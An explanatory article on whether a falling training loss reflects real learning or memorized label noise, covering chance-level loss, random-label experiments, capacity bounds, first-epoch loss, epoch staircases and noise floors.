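# Telling whether a falling training loss reflects learning or memorized noise

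## What a training curve measures

A training curve plots a machine-learning model's loss against the amount of training it has had. The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit its training examples, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A falling curve therefore shows that the adjustments are improving the fit. It doesn't show that the model has learned the *intended concept*, the rule or property people wanted it to learn, although they usually want to read the curve that way. A model can also bring its training loss to zero by storing the answers to its training examples, including the wrong answers, and then be useless on anything new.

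Memorized noise is the greatest worry in large neural networks, which can store a great deal. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that when a model is flexible enough to fit any labels, low training error doesn't guarantee low error on new examples. It doesn't imply high error on new examples either, so the training curve alone can't show whether the model has learned or memorized noise.

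### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns an *input*, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It is trained on inputs paired with *labels*, the classes that a person or an automatic process has assigned to them. The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. The worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* sorts small grey pictures of clothing into ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels. To score a category, the formula multiplies each pixel by a weight for that category, then adds the results and a constant. The weights and constants for all ten categories total 7,850 parameters. The softmax then turns the ten scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

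Training starts with weights near zero. The program takes a batch of 256 examples and computes the predictions and the *gradient* of the loss, which measures, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed a little. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the training data is an *epoch*. With 60,000 pictures, an epoch takes 235 steps. The example runs for ten epochs, so each picture is used ten times to adjust the parameters.

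Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* derives that, for this kind of model, the gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label. This formula is the same whether or not the label is correct. Suppose the model gives a picture of a chicken a probability of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. If the label is "chicken", the update raises the chicken score in proportion to 0.31. If an annotator wrote "dog" by mistake, the update raises the dog score in proportion to 0.90, which is almost three times as much.

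### The loss and its chance level

The usual loss for classifiers is *cross-entropy*. For one example it is

$$\ell = -\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. The training loss is the average of $\ell$ over the training examples. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.37 if the label is "chicken" and 2.30 if it is "dog". It approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so confident mistakes are expensive.

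A loss of 1.2 is hard to interpret without knowing the loss of a model that has no information about how inputs relate to labels. The best such a model can do is assign each class a probability equal to its overall frequency. With $k$ equally common classes, each probability is $1/k$ and the loss is $\ln k$. This loss is the *chance level*, which is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. A classifier with near-zero weights should start close to $\ln k$. In his guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommends checking this before going further.

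If some classes are more common than others, the chance level is lower. In a two-class problem where 90% of the labels fall in one class, it is $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1$, or about 0.33. A model that starts at 0.693 can therefore cut its loss by about half by learning the class frequencies, without using the inputs. Karpathy's guide describes a simple control, which is to train the same model with every input set to zero and see how far the loss falls.

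Loss also differs from *accuracy*, the fraction of examples for which the class the model rates most probable matches the label. When the model already classifies an example correctly, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the prediction. So the last part of a curve's fall toward zero may reflect only growing confidence.

### Training, validation and test data

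*Generalization* means performing well on examples that were not used in training. To measure it, practitioners split their data into three sets before training. They fit the model's parameters to the training data, use the validation data to make choices such as the model's size or the number of epochs, and leave the test data unused until the end. Only the test data are *held-out data* in the strict sense, because they are not used for training or for any choice made during it.

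Using the same test points to choose a model and to report its error can make the error look too low. *Generalization*, a set of 2026 course notes from Boston University, simulates an analyst who fits up to 50 variants of a model to 14 data points, scores each on the same six test points, and reports the best score. Over 1,000 repetitions, the true error of the chosen model stopped improving after about five variants had been scored. The reported error kept falling, and by twenty variants it was lower than any real model could achieve.

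In the clothing example, training accuracy ends near 84% and validation accuracy near 83%. The small gap is expected because 7,850 parameters can't store the labels of 60,000 pictures one by one. To reach this accuracy, the model had to find patterns that many pictures share. A low training loss is stronger evidence of learning when the model has less capacity to memorize.

### Zero loss without a rule

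A lookup table is the opposite extreme, a model that stores every training input with its label and learns no rule. It puts probability 1 on the stored label for any input it lists, for a loss of $-\ln 1 = 0$, and spreads its probability evenly across the classes for any other input. With ten equally common classes, it has 100% accuracy and zero loss on the training data, but 10% accuracy and a loss of 2.303 on all other inputs. Shuffling the labels before filling in the table would still give zero training loss, provided no input occurs twice with different labels.

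The table also produces a plausible training curve. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and a program fills in 1,000 entries per step. The average training loss is 2.072 after one step, 1.151 after five and zero after ten. Anyone who saw only that plot would think training had gone well, but the loss on new examples would have stayed at 2.303 throughout.

A neural network can memorize its training data, much as a lookup table does. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers to zero training error on random labels.

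A method can store its training examples and still generalize. The 1-nearest-neighbor method also keeps the whole training set, and it gives a new input the label of the most similar stored one. Its training error is always zero, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* points out, yet it can predict well. Unlike the table, it uses a measure of similarity, so the stored labels help it predict new cases if similar inputs tend to share a label.

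### Noise and memorization

*Noise* is the part of the labels that nobody could predict from the inputs. It includes random annotation errors and the effect of anything that influences the label but is missing from the data. For example, a blurry photograph might have a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt, with nothing in the pixels to determine which.

Label noise limits how low a model can get its loss by learning alone. If a photograph has a 60% chance of being given one label and a 40% chance of being given another, the best possible prediction is 0.6 and 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.67. A model that averages well below this on many such photographs in its training data must be reproducing individual labels. So if the labels are known to contain noise, a training loss of zero is evidence that the model has fitted some of that noise.

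The Boston University notes use a small example to show how fitting noise affects predictions. They take ten points from a sine wave, add random noise to each, and fit polynomials of increasing degree. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, enough to pass through all ten points, so its training error is zero, but it swings wildly between the points. On new points from the same source, the error is lowest at degree 3.

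*Memorization* is fitting a training example in a way that depends on having seen that example and does not help on new ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) describes the intuition that brute-force memorization does not use patterns that examples share. Researchers can, in principle, measure the dependence on a single example by training models with and without it and comparing how well they do on it. The difference is the example's *counterfactual memorization*. Measuring it directly takes a great deal of compute because every example needs its own set of retrained models, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it by training models on random subsets of the data.

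A correctly labelled training example can have a high counterfactual score because it is rare. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports scores for training examples that contain a rare digit, using 100 models each trained on a random 80% of 40,000 examples. Including such an example in the training data lowered the loss on it by 2.41 on average and by 80 in the most extreme case. Storing a correct rare example may be useful because new examples like it will turn up. Feldman and Zhang call this the long tail theory. They tested it by deleting memorized examples and measuring the effect on test accuracy, and their findings fit the theory. Counterfactual scores therefore include some useful storage, which is not memorization as defined here.

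### Four explanations for a falling curve

Take a spam filter whose training loss has dropped close to zero. At least four things could be behind it:

- The filter has learned the intended concept, and responds to what makes a message unsolicited advertising.
- It has learned a different rule that happens to fit. Perhaps all the spam in the training data came through one mail server, and the filter responds to the server's name.
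- It has memorized noise. Some users reported newsletters as spam by mistake, and the filter reproduces those reports message by message.
- Where the test score has risen too, there may be *leakage*: information has reached training or evaluation that would not be available in real use, and it inflates the score. Copies of one advertisement might sit in both the training and the test data (leakage takes several other forms).

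The training loss can look the same whether a spam filter has learned the true rule, relies on a shortcut such as the mail server's name, or has memorized noise. An ordinary test score helps detect memorized noise, because noise doesn't help the filter classify new messages. It is much less useful for detecting the shortcut if the test messages come from the same collection as the training messages, because the server's name works equally well on both. The filter then fails only when spammers change servers. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) argues that in realistic tasks generally, new examples can share so many incidental features with the training data that high test accuracy does not show whether a model has learned the true rule or a shortcut.

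Leakage is worse because it can give the wrong model the higher test score. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter on generalization describes two students who prepare for an exam using past exams. One memorizes every past answer, while the other has a poor memory but sees patterns and gets 90% of questions right, whether they are old or new. If the examiner reuses old questions, the memorizer gets the higher score, 100%.

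### Learning and memorization in one model

A single network can both learn a rule and memorize noise. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with answers in which every digit was wrong. By the end, the model was almost perfect on the correct training sums, the wrong ones, and new sums, as measured by the first digit of the answer. Applying only the rule of addition would have given 95% accuracy on the training data, so the model must have memorized the wrong answers, and this barely affected its ability to add.

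Learning and memorization overlapped inside the network. Du and colleagues read out the model's provisional answer at an intermediate layer on sums for which it had memorized a wrong answer. They found the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model was still working out the right sum and then overriding it. The memorized answers depended on information spread over several parts of the input and the intermediate results, so the model had not built anything like a lookup table.

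Liu and Lu tested much higher noise levels. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. At 80%, the networks' raw answers to new problems were poor. But networks of this type represent the rule as regular waves in their weights, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, test accuracy became nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorized labels had interfered with their answers. The filter worked because Liu and Lu already knew what the rule should look like inside the network. A generic method of picking out important neurons, which didn't use that knowledge, recovered much less. For most real tasks nobody has that knowledge, so a poor test score can't rule out that a network has learned the rule.

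## Neural networks can fit labels that mean nothing

If the labels in a dataset have no connection to the inputs, a network has no rule to learn and can reach a low training loss only by memorizing. Zhang and colleagues tested how much ordinary image classifiers can memorize by taking networks that generalize well on real data and training them again on random labels with the same settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training time grew only by a small constant factor, although the researchers had expected training to fail or at least slow down a lot.

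### The random-label experiment

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of the data:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partially corrupted labels: each image has a fixed probability of receiving a random class in place of its label.
- Random labels: every image receives a random class.
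- Shuffled pixels: one rearrangement of the pixels applies to all the images, in both the training and the test set.
- Random pixels: each image has its own rearrangement.
- Gaussian: random noise with the same mean and variance as the original pixels replaces each image.

The random labels stay fixed during training. A photograph of a frog labeled "truck" keeps that label in every epoch, so the network can memorize the pairing.

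The table shows the results of training on true and random labels without measures against overfitting. The Inception and AlexNet models are reduced versions of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The other two are fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
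|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

With true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy. The small Inception network therefore had the same training accuracy with true labels, when it classified 86% of new photographs correctly, as with random labels, when it classified 10% correctly, the level expected by chance. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly. Someone who saw only the random-label curve couldn't notice this delay, because they would have no other curve to compare it with.

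The networks also fitted the other versions of the data. With partially corrupted labels, they fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily toward 90%. At intermediate levels, they learned whatever signal remained and memorized the rest. They also fitted images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from each other than photographs of similar things do, which makes it easier to give each one its own label.

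Networks can memorize large datasets too. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a full-size Inception network on random ImageNet labels, without tuning any settings for the task, and it reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy. With true labels and its usual safeguards against overfitting, the same design had lower training accuracy, 92.18%, but 77.84% test accuracy. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) infer from this experiment that training performance could tell us "nothing at all" about performance on new examples.

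### What regularization prevents

*Regularization* is any change to training that discourages overfitting. Weight decay pulls all the weights toward zero at every step. Dropout switches off a random subset of a layer's outputs at each step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Data augmentation replaces each training image with randomly altered copies, such as cropped, flipped or rotated ones.

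At their default strengths, weight decay and data augmentation mostly failed to stop networks from memorizing random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the small Inception network and the network with three hidden layers still fitted all the random labels, and the network with one hidden layer fitted 99.21%. Only AlexNet failed to converge. Inception also fitted more than 99% of random labels with data augmentation, but Zhang and colleagues had to train it for more epochs and raise a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999 (apparently the factor that shrinks the step size after each epoch).

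On ImageNet, weight decay lowered training accuracy on random labels from 95.20% to 87.81%. Adding dropout raised it to 91.18%, which is odd and may just be variation between runs. In both cases, the network still memorized the labels of more than a million images. The use of weight decay and dropout is therefore not a good reason to believe that a model hasn't memorized its labels.

Regularization helps with real labels, but the networks generalized without it. Turning off all three regularization methods on ImageNet cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the chance level of 0.1%.

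### Rademacher complexity

The results also undermined a standard way of guaranteeing that a model will generalize. The idea behind the guarantee is sensible. If a family of models is too limited to fit random labels, then a good fit to real labels is unlikely to be a fluke. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a family can fit random labels. For two classes, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

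$$\mathrm{Rad}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{f \in F}\bigl(s_1 f(x_1) + s_2 f(x_2) + \dots + s_n f(x_n)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of functions the model can compute with some setting of its parameters, and each $s_i$ is a label chosen by a coin flip. The product $s_i f(x_i)$ is $1$ if the prediction matches the coin flip and $-1$ if it doesn't, so the average over the $n$ inputs is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a function that is right half the time. The maximum picks the function that best fits the coin flips, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all their possible outcomes. The result is 0 if $F$ contains only one function and 1 if the model can fit any labels.

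Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, state the guarantee in its usual form. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $f$ in the family satisfies

$$E_{\text{new}}(f) \le E_{\text{train}}(f) + \mathrm{Rad}(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $E_{\text{train}}(f)$ is the error rate on the training data and $E_{\text{new}}(f)$ is the error rate on new data from the same source.

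With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.018. If a model has zero training error and comes from a family with complexity 0.05, its error on new data is at most 6.8%, with 95% confidence. But if a network can fit nearly any random labels, its complexity is close to 1 and the bound is about 1.018. No error rate can be above 1, so this bound gives no information. The formula applies to two-class problems and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same observations hold for two-class versions of the task.

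They draw the same conclusion about two other classical measures. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way, and it fails for the same reason as Rademacher complexity. Uniform stability measures how much a trained model can change when one training example changes. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels.

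*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the classical account can't be defended by supposing that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of what the architecture allows. If that part were simple, training could not have fitted random labels, and the training error would have stayed high.

The same networks generalized when trained on true labels, so their ability to fit meaningless ones doesn't show that large networks can't generalize. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, draws the narrower conclusion that generalization bounds which depend only on the architecture are usually too weak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that other bounds, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, can be informative even for models with billions of parameters. A PAC-Bayes bound starts from a preference among solutions, fixed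 before training, and gets looser the further training moves from that preference. It doesn't get looser merely because the model could have fitted something else.

The source of a network's preference for good solutions is less clear. Zhang and colleagues looked at linear models, where the mathematics is tractable. Gradient training that starts from zero weights finds the linear model with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data exactly. On handwritten digits, this kind of fit had a test error of only 1.2% without regularization. But small weights can't be the whole explanation, because a preprocessing step that halved the test error also increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

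There is some direct evidence that networks fit real labels more easily than random ones. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured how many examples a network could fit with correct labels and how many with random ones. The bigger the advantage for correct labels, the smaller the gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for plain ones. So we learn little about a network from its ability to fit random labels alone, but more from comparing that with its ability to fit correct ones. The shuffled-label control makes this kind of comparison on a project's own data.

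### A network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any labels at all. For $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each, a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ parameters is enough. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose $d$ weights that turn each input into a single number, such that no two inputs get the same number. Put the inputs in order, $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$.
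2. Create $n$ hidden units with thresholds $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. Unit $j$ outputs $\max(x - b_j, 0)$, so it is silent for every input below its threshold.
3. Choose the output weights one at a time. Only the first unit responds to $x_1$, so its weight can be set to give the right answer there. Only the first two respond to $x_2$, so the second weight can correct whatever the first one gets wrong, and so on up to $x_n$.

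For example, three inputs could become 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and target outputs of 1, 0 and 1. At the first input, unit 1 outputs 0.5, so its weight must be 2. At the second input, unit 1 contributes 3 and unit 2 outputs 0.5, so unit 2's weight must be −6 to bring the total to 0. The same calculation at the third input gives unit 3 a weight of 10. Each new weight corrects the error left by the earlier ones, so this method can fit any targets.

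After cropping, each CIFAR-10 image in these experiments has 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers. The construction therefore needs 102,352 parameters to fit 50,000 labels (with the classes numbered 0 to 9), about 6% of the number in the small Inception network. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient training would find them. The network it describes is also 50,000 units wide, unlike anything people use in practice.

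### A capacity budget

We can also measure how much a network stores in bits. A label drawn uniformly from ten classes carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million parameters and fitted all of these labels, so it stored at least 0.1 bits per parameter. To find out how much more it could have stored, we need an estimate of the most a parameter can store.

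Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much random data small GPT-2-style models could memorize. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another, so the models could learn only the sequences themselves. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the trained model's predictions to encode the data. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because gradient training may miss solutions that store more.

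Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method and got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models were also transformers, but had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. The task was closer to classification, mapping four random tokens to one of 115 random labels, and they counted only the bits in the labels. They also trained with strong weight decay and dropout. They describe the result as the storage their models achieved, and it is not an upper limit for the architecture.

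At 3.6 bits per parameter, 1.65 million parameters could hold about 5.9 million bits, 36 times what the random CIFAR-10 labels need. At 0.785 bits per parameter, they could hold 1.3 million bits, nearly eight times what the labels need. Both estimates are rough because neither per-parameter figure comes from a convolutional image classifier, but even the lower one suggests the network has more than enough capacity to hold the labels.

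By the same calculation, however, the softmax classifier of clothing pictures was too small to store its 60,000 training labels individually. Storing random labels from ten classes would take about 199,000 bits, or 25 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the classifier could hold only about 28,000 bits, enough for roughly 14% of the labels.

The number of bits in the labels only partly determines how hard they are to fit. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that random labels became easier to fit as the number of classes grew, even though each label then carried more information. Their explanation is that with few classes, a network must put many images that look nothing alike into the same class, which conflicts with its built-in biases. They also found that convolutional networks fitted more random labels per parameter than plain networks or vision transformers (which process an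 image as a series of patches). So there is no fixed ratio between a network's parameters and the number of random labels it can memorize.

### Room to memorize and actual memorization

A network with enough capacity to store its labels won't necessarily do so. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger samples until the networks could no longer reach 100% training accuracy, retrying each failure with three new random starts. The networks usually failed at far fewer examples than they had parameters. The number of examples a network can fit therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the network's size. Weight decay, for instance, reduced it.

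Song and Ye give a clearer case, in which networks learn to divide whole numbers modulo a prime. Some of their models had more than enough estimated capacity to memorize every training answer, yet they learned the rule straight away. In larger models, memorization was faster and came first, and the models performed well on new problems only later (a delay known as grokking). Song and Ye hypothesize that the outcome depends on whether memorizing the answers or learning the rule is faster at a given model size.

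Training on correct labels leaves information about individual examples in a network. Becker and colleagues measured this with a *random label prediction head*, an extra output layer attached to a network during ordinary training. They gave each training image a second label, picked at random from up to 100,000 possibilities, and trained the head to predict it from the network's internal activations. The head's errors changed only the head, so they did not train the rest of the network to store the random labels. By the end of training, a head on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. When they trained a head on the same network before it had learned anything, the head failed.

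The network's activations had become specific enough to each image for a single extra layer to attach arbitrary labels to them. This doesn't show that the network had memorized noise, because details of individual images can also be useful. Becker and colleagues tested whether they were by penalizing the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, to 68.5%, but fell on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images. When they added label noise to ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially. They suggest that storing details of particular images helps when data are sparse, which fits the long tail theory. They also found that dropout and weight decay lowered the extra layer's accuracy, so these methods restrain memorization, although their default settings don't prevent it.

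### What networks learn from random labels

A network trained on random labels can still learn about the images themselves. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled photographs and then retrained them on different photographs. In some setups, the retrained networks learned faster than a network starting from scratch, even after the researchers corrected for the growth of the weights. They showed that the first-layer filters had come to match the main directions in which small patches of the images vary. With a different initial scale and a different number of random classes, however, retraining was slower than starting from scratch, which they attributed to later layers having become too specialized.

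The effect is much larger with data augmentation. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained a network on random CIFAR-10 labels and then checked whether its internal features were any use. For each test photograph, they found the 20 training photographs with the most similar features and predicted the class from the *true* labels of those 20. The results were:

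| Training | Accuracy using the network's features |
|---|---|
| None (initial random weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels, with augmentation | 91.3% |

Without augmentation, memorizing random labels destroyed most of the useful structure the network started with. When augmentation was added, the network still fit every random label, but it also learned features nearly as good as those learned from true labels without augmentation. Only the last layers memorized the labels. Features from the earlier layers predicted the true classes well and the random labels poorly, and in the last layers this was reversed.

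Augmentation gives all the altered copies of a photograph the same random label, so the network can still learn from the labels that these copies belong together. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that there are too many copies to store one by one, so the network has to find a representation that stays the same when a photograph is cropped, flipped or recoloured. Such a representation is also good for recognizing objects.

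Two further experiments support this. When the researchers gave every altered copy its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as the number of copies grew, and eventually the network could not fit them within 5,000 epochs. When they replaced the altered copies with different photographs from the same true class, all sharing one random label, the features were no better than without augmentation. Learning good features from random labels therefore seems to require close copies of the same picture. A network trained on random labels can be worthless as a classifier and still contain good features, so studies of what a network represents internally can't treat it as a baseline that has learned nothing.

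### Disagreement on new inputs

Networks that start from different weights fit the same random labels in different ways. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same CIFAR-10 images with the same random labels, changing only the initial weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident as training went on and disagreed more with each other. For any given new image, the networks' predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes. Twenty networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less.

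This means the networks can't all be giving a new image the label of the most similar training image while measuring similarity in the same way, because their predictions would then match. Attri and Guth also found that the networks don't store examples independently, as a lookup table would. The more random labels there were to memorize, the fewer times the network had to see each one. Their fitted curve implies about 59 passes through the data to reach 95% training accuracy with 3,125 examples, and about 36 with 50,000. A pass through a larger dataset contains more training steps, which could partly explain the effect, but it remained when they held the number of steps per pass roughly constant. They don't know what causes it, and they ran each setting only once.

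A team can measure disagreement by training the same model several times from different starting weights and comparing the predictions on new data, which doesn't need labels. Earlier work that Attri and Guth cite found that the rate of disagreement closely tracks the error rate on new examples. High confidence together with wide disagreement is a strong warning sign of memorization. Agreement is less informative. For example, several spam filters trained on the same messages could all have learned to respond to the name of the mail server.

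## What the shape of a curve can and cannot tell you

A training curve is easiest to trust during the first pass through the data. If no examples repeat and the loss on each batch is computed before the model trains on that batch, the model can't lower the curve by memorizing answers, because it is always tested on examples it hasn't seen.

### Loss on the first pass

Let $\theta_{t-1}$ be the model's parameters after $t-1$ batches. They depend only on those earlier batches. If batch $B_t$ is a fresh random draw from the same source, then

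$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\theta_{t-1}; B_t)\,\big|\,\theta_{t-1}\bigr] = L(\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\ell(\theta; B)$ is the average loss on a batch and $L(\theta)$ is the expected loss on new examples. So each point on the curve is an unbiased estimate of held-out loss, meaning that it is noisy but right on average. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the language model Chinchilla, relies on this. It uses smoothed training loss in place of test loss, because its models trained on fewer tokens than the whole corpus contained. (Smoothing averages over recent batches, so the curve reads slightly high while the loss is falling.)

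The lookup table from the first section shows why it matters when the loss is measured. Its training loss fell steadily to zero over ten steps. If the program had instead scored each batch before storing it, the loss would have stayed at chance level for all ten steps, then dropped to zero at the start of the second pass.

Real networks show a milder version of this. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) measured how single training steps changed the loss of several networks on CIFAR-10. Each step changed the loss on its own batch far more than the loss on the full training set or the test set, and those two changed by about the same amount. A program that logs the batch loss after the update therefore mostly records the effect of having just trained on that batch.

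The estimate also depends on the order of the data. If the examples come sorted by topic, the next batch isn't a random draw from the whole source. And like any test on data from the same source, first-pass loss can't expose a shortcut such as the mail server's name. Still, a first-pass curve well below chance level is real evidence that the model has learned something that carries over to new examples. (The sum of the first-pass losses also gives a description length for the labels, which is useful for testing probes.)

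### The second epoch

From the second epoch on, the model has already seen every example, so the logged loss no longer estimates held-out loss. In some runs the change is visible in the curve. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) describes a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs. The training loss dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch, and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second. It barely moved within the second and third epochs.

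Howard and Whitaker first suspected a bug, but other developers had seen the same staircase with different training code. To test whether memorization caused it, they trained for two epochs with the examples in the same order. In each epoch they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over the first tenth of the batches and then gradually lowered it. In the second epoch, the training loss plunged on batches first seen at a high learning rate, then rose on those first seen at a low one. Memorization explains this well, because the model had changed less in response to those later batches during the first epoch. A companion write-up, *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example*, compared three epochs on 5,000 examples with one epoch on 15,000. The single-epoch run had no sudden drops.

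The height of the first step, about 0.3 in this case, is a rough estimate of how much better the model does on examples it has seen once than on new ones. Just before the epoch boundary, the logged loss estimates the loss on new examples, and just after it, the loss on examples the model has seen once. A curve without steps does not rule out memorization. Howard and Whitaker show an image classifier whose curve gives no sign of where the epochs begin, because the network needs many passes to learn any one image.

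A second pass over the data can also ruin a model. The AI company Cohere saw this in the *reward models* it trained while developing its language model Command A. Reward models learn from human comparisons of answers to score how much people would prefer an answer. On a second epoch over the same data, Cohere's reward models memorized heavily and their performance collapsed. Cohere therefore trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples before moving on to about 350,000 high-quality ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had reported that multiple epochs quickly overfitted the reward model and clearly worsened its validation loss, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

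Training for several epochs doesn't always cause collapse, though. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained reward models for five epochs without a significant fall in accuracy on evaluation examples. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also trained small reward models for five epochs and found only minor variation in validation loss. The models, data and measures differed, and the choice of measure matters because loss can get worse while accuracy holds steady. A held-out check is needed to tell which of these outcomes accompanies a low second-epoch training loss.

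Duplicates cause the same problem within a single epoch. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), a language model was trained on short stories, some of them repeated many times, and its loss on the repeated ones fell almost to zero. If such repeats made up 10% of a corpus and the loss on everything else was 3.0, the logged loss would be 2.7. Even so, the model trained with the repeats had a lower validation loss than one trained after filtering them out.

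### The noise floor

After the first epoch, a training curve can still reveal memorization if the labels contain a known amount of noise, because noise limits how low the loss can go by learning alone. Suppose a task has two classes and random errors have flipped 20% of the labels. The best possible model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, for an expected loss on new data of

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.500.$$

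Its accuracy, scored against the noisy labels, is 80%. These two figures are the *noise floor*, though for accuracy it is a ceiling. A model whose training figures are clearly better than these is memorizing noise. If training accuracy is 97%, for instance, correctly labelled examples account for at most 80 points. At least 17 points must come from the 20% of examples that are wrongly labelled, so the model is reproducing at least 85% of the wrong labels.

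With $k$ classes, and a fraction $q$ of labels replaced by a wrong class chosen at random, the loss floor is

$$-(1-q)\ln(1-q) - q\ln\frac{q}{k-1}.$$

For ten classes and 40% wrong labels, this is 1.55, and the best accuracy is 60%.

The smaller the dataset, the further the training loss must fall below the floor to count as "clearly better." In the two-class example, the best possible model's average loss varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.018 on 1,000 examples and 0.0055 on 10,000, so a training loss of 0.48 is unremarkable on 1,000 examples but suspicious on 10,000.

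Uncertainty about the noise rate usually matters more. If experts recheck 400 randomly chosen labels and find 80 wrong, the true rate could easily be between 16% and 24%, which puts the loss floor between 0.44 and 0.55.

The loss floor also depends on what "20% noise" means. Some researchers flip 20% of the labels to a wrong class, while others redraw 20% at random, which leaves some of them correct. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020) uses redrawing in its mathematical model. With two classes, redrawing 20% of the labels makes only 10% wrong, so the loss floor is 0.325, with an accuracy of 90%.

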